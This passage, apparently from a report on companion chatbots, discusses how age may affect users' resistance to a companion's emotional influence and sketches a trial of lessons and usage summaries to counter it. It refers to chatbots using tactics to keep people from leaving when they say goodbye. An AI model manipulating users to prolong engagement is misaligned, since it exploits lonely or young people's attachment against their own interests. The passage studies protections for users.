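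It is also unclear how age affects people's ability to resist a companion chatbot's influence. Younger people confide in chatbots more and leave more personal judgements to them, which gives a companion more opportunities to influence them. This greater exposure does not show that they resist less well than older people once they are attached. De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research, noting that they make up a large share of companion users and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence. Older adults who live alone could benefit more from a companion but also be harmed more by depending on one, and the farewell and daily-use experiments did not focus on them.

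A trial could assign users of different ages to a lesson on the tactics chatbots use when people say goodbye, a weekly summary of their own use, or neither, and follow them for several months. The researchers would need to measure hours of use, how often people stayed after they had wanted to leave, how much time they spent with others, and whether they still had somewhere to turn for comfort. If they measured only hours, a lesson that drove lonely people away from a helpful companion would count as a success.
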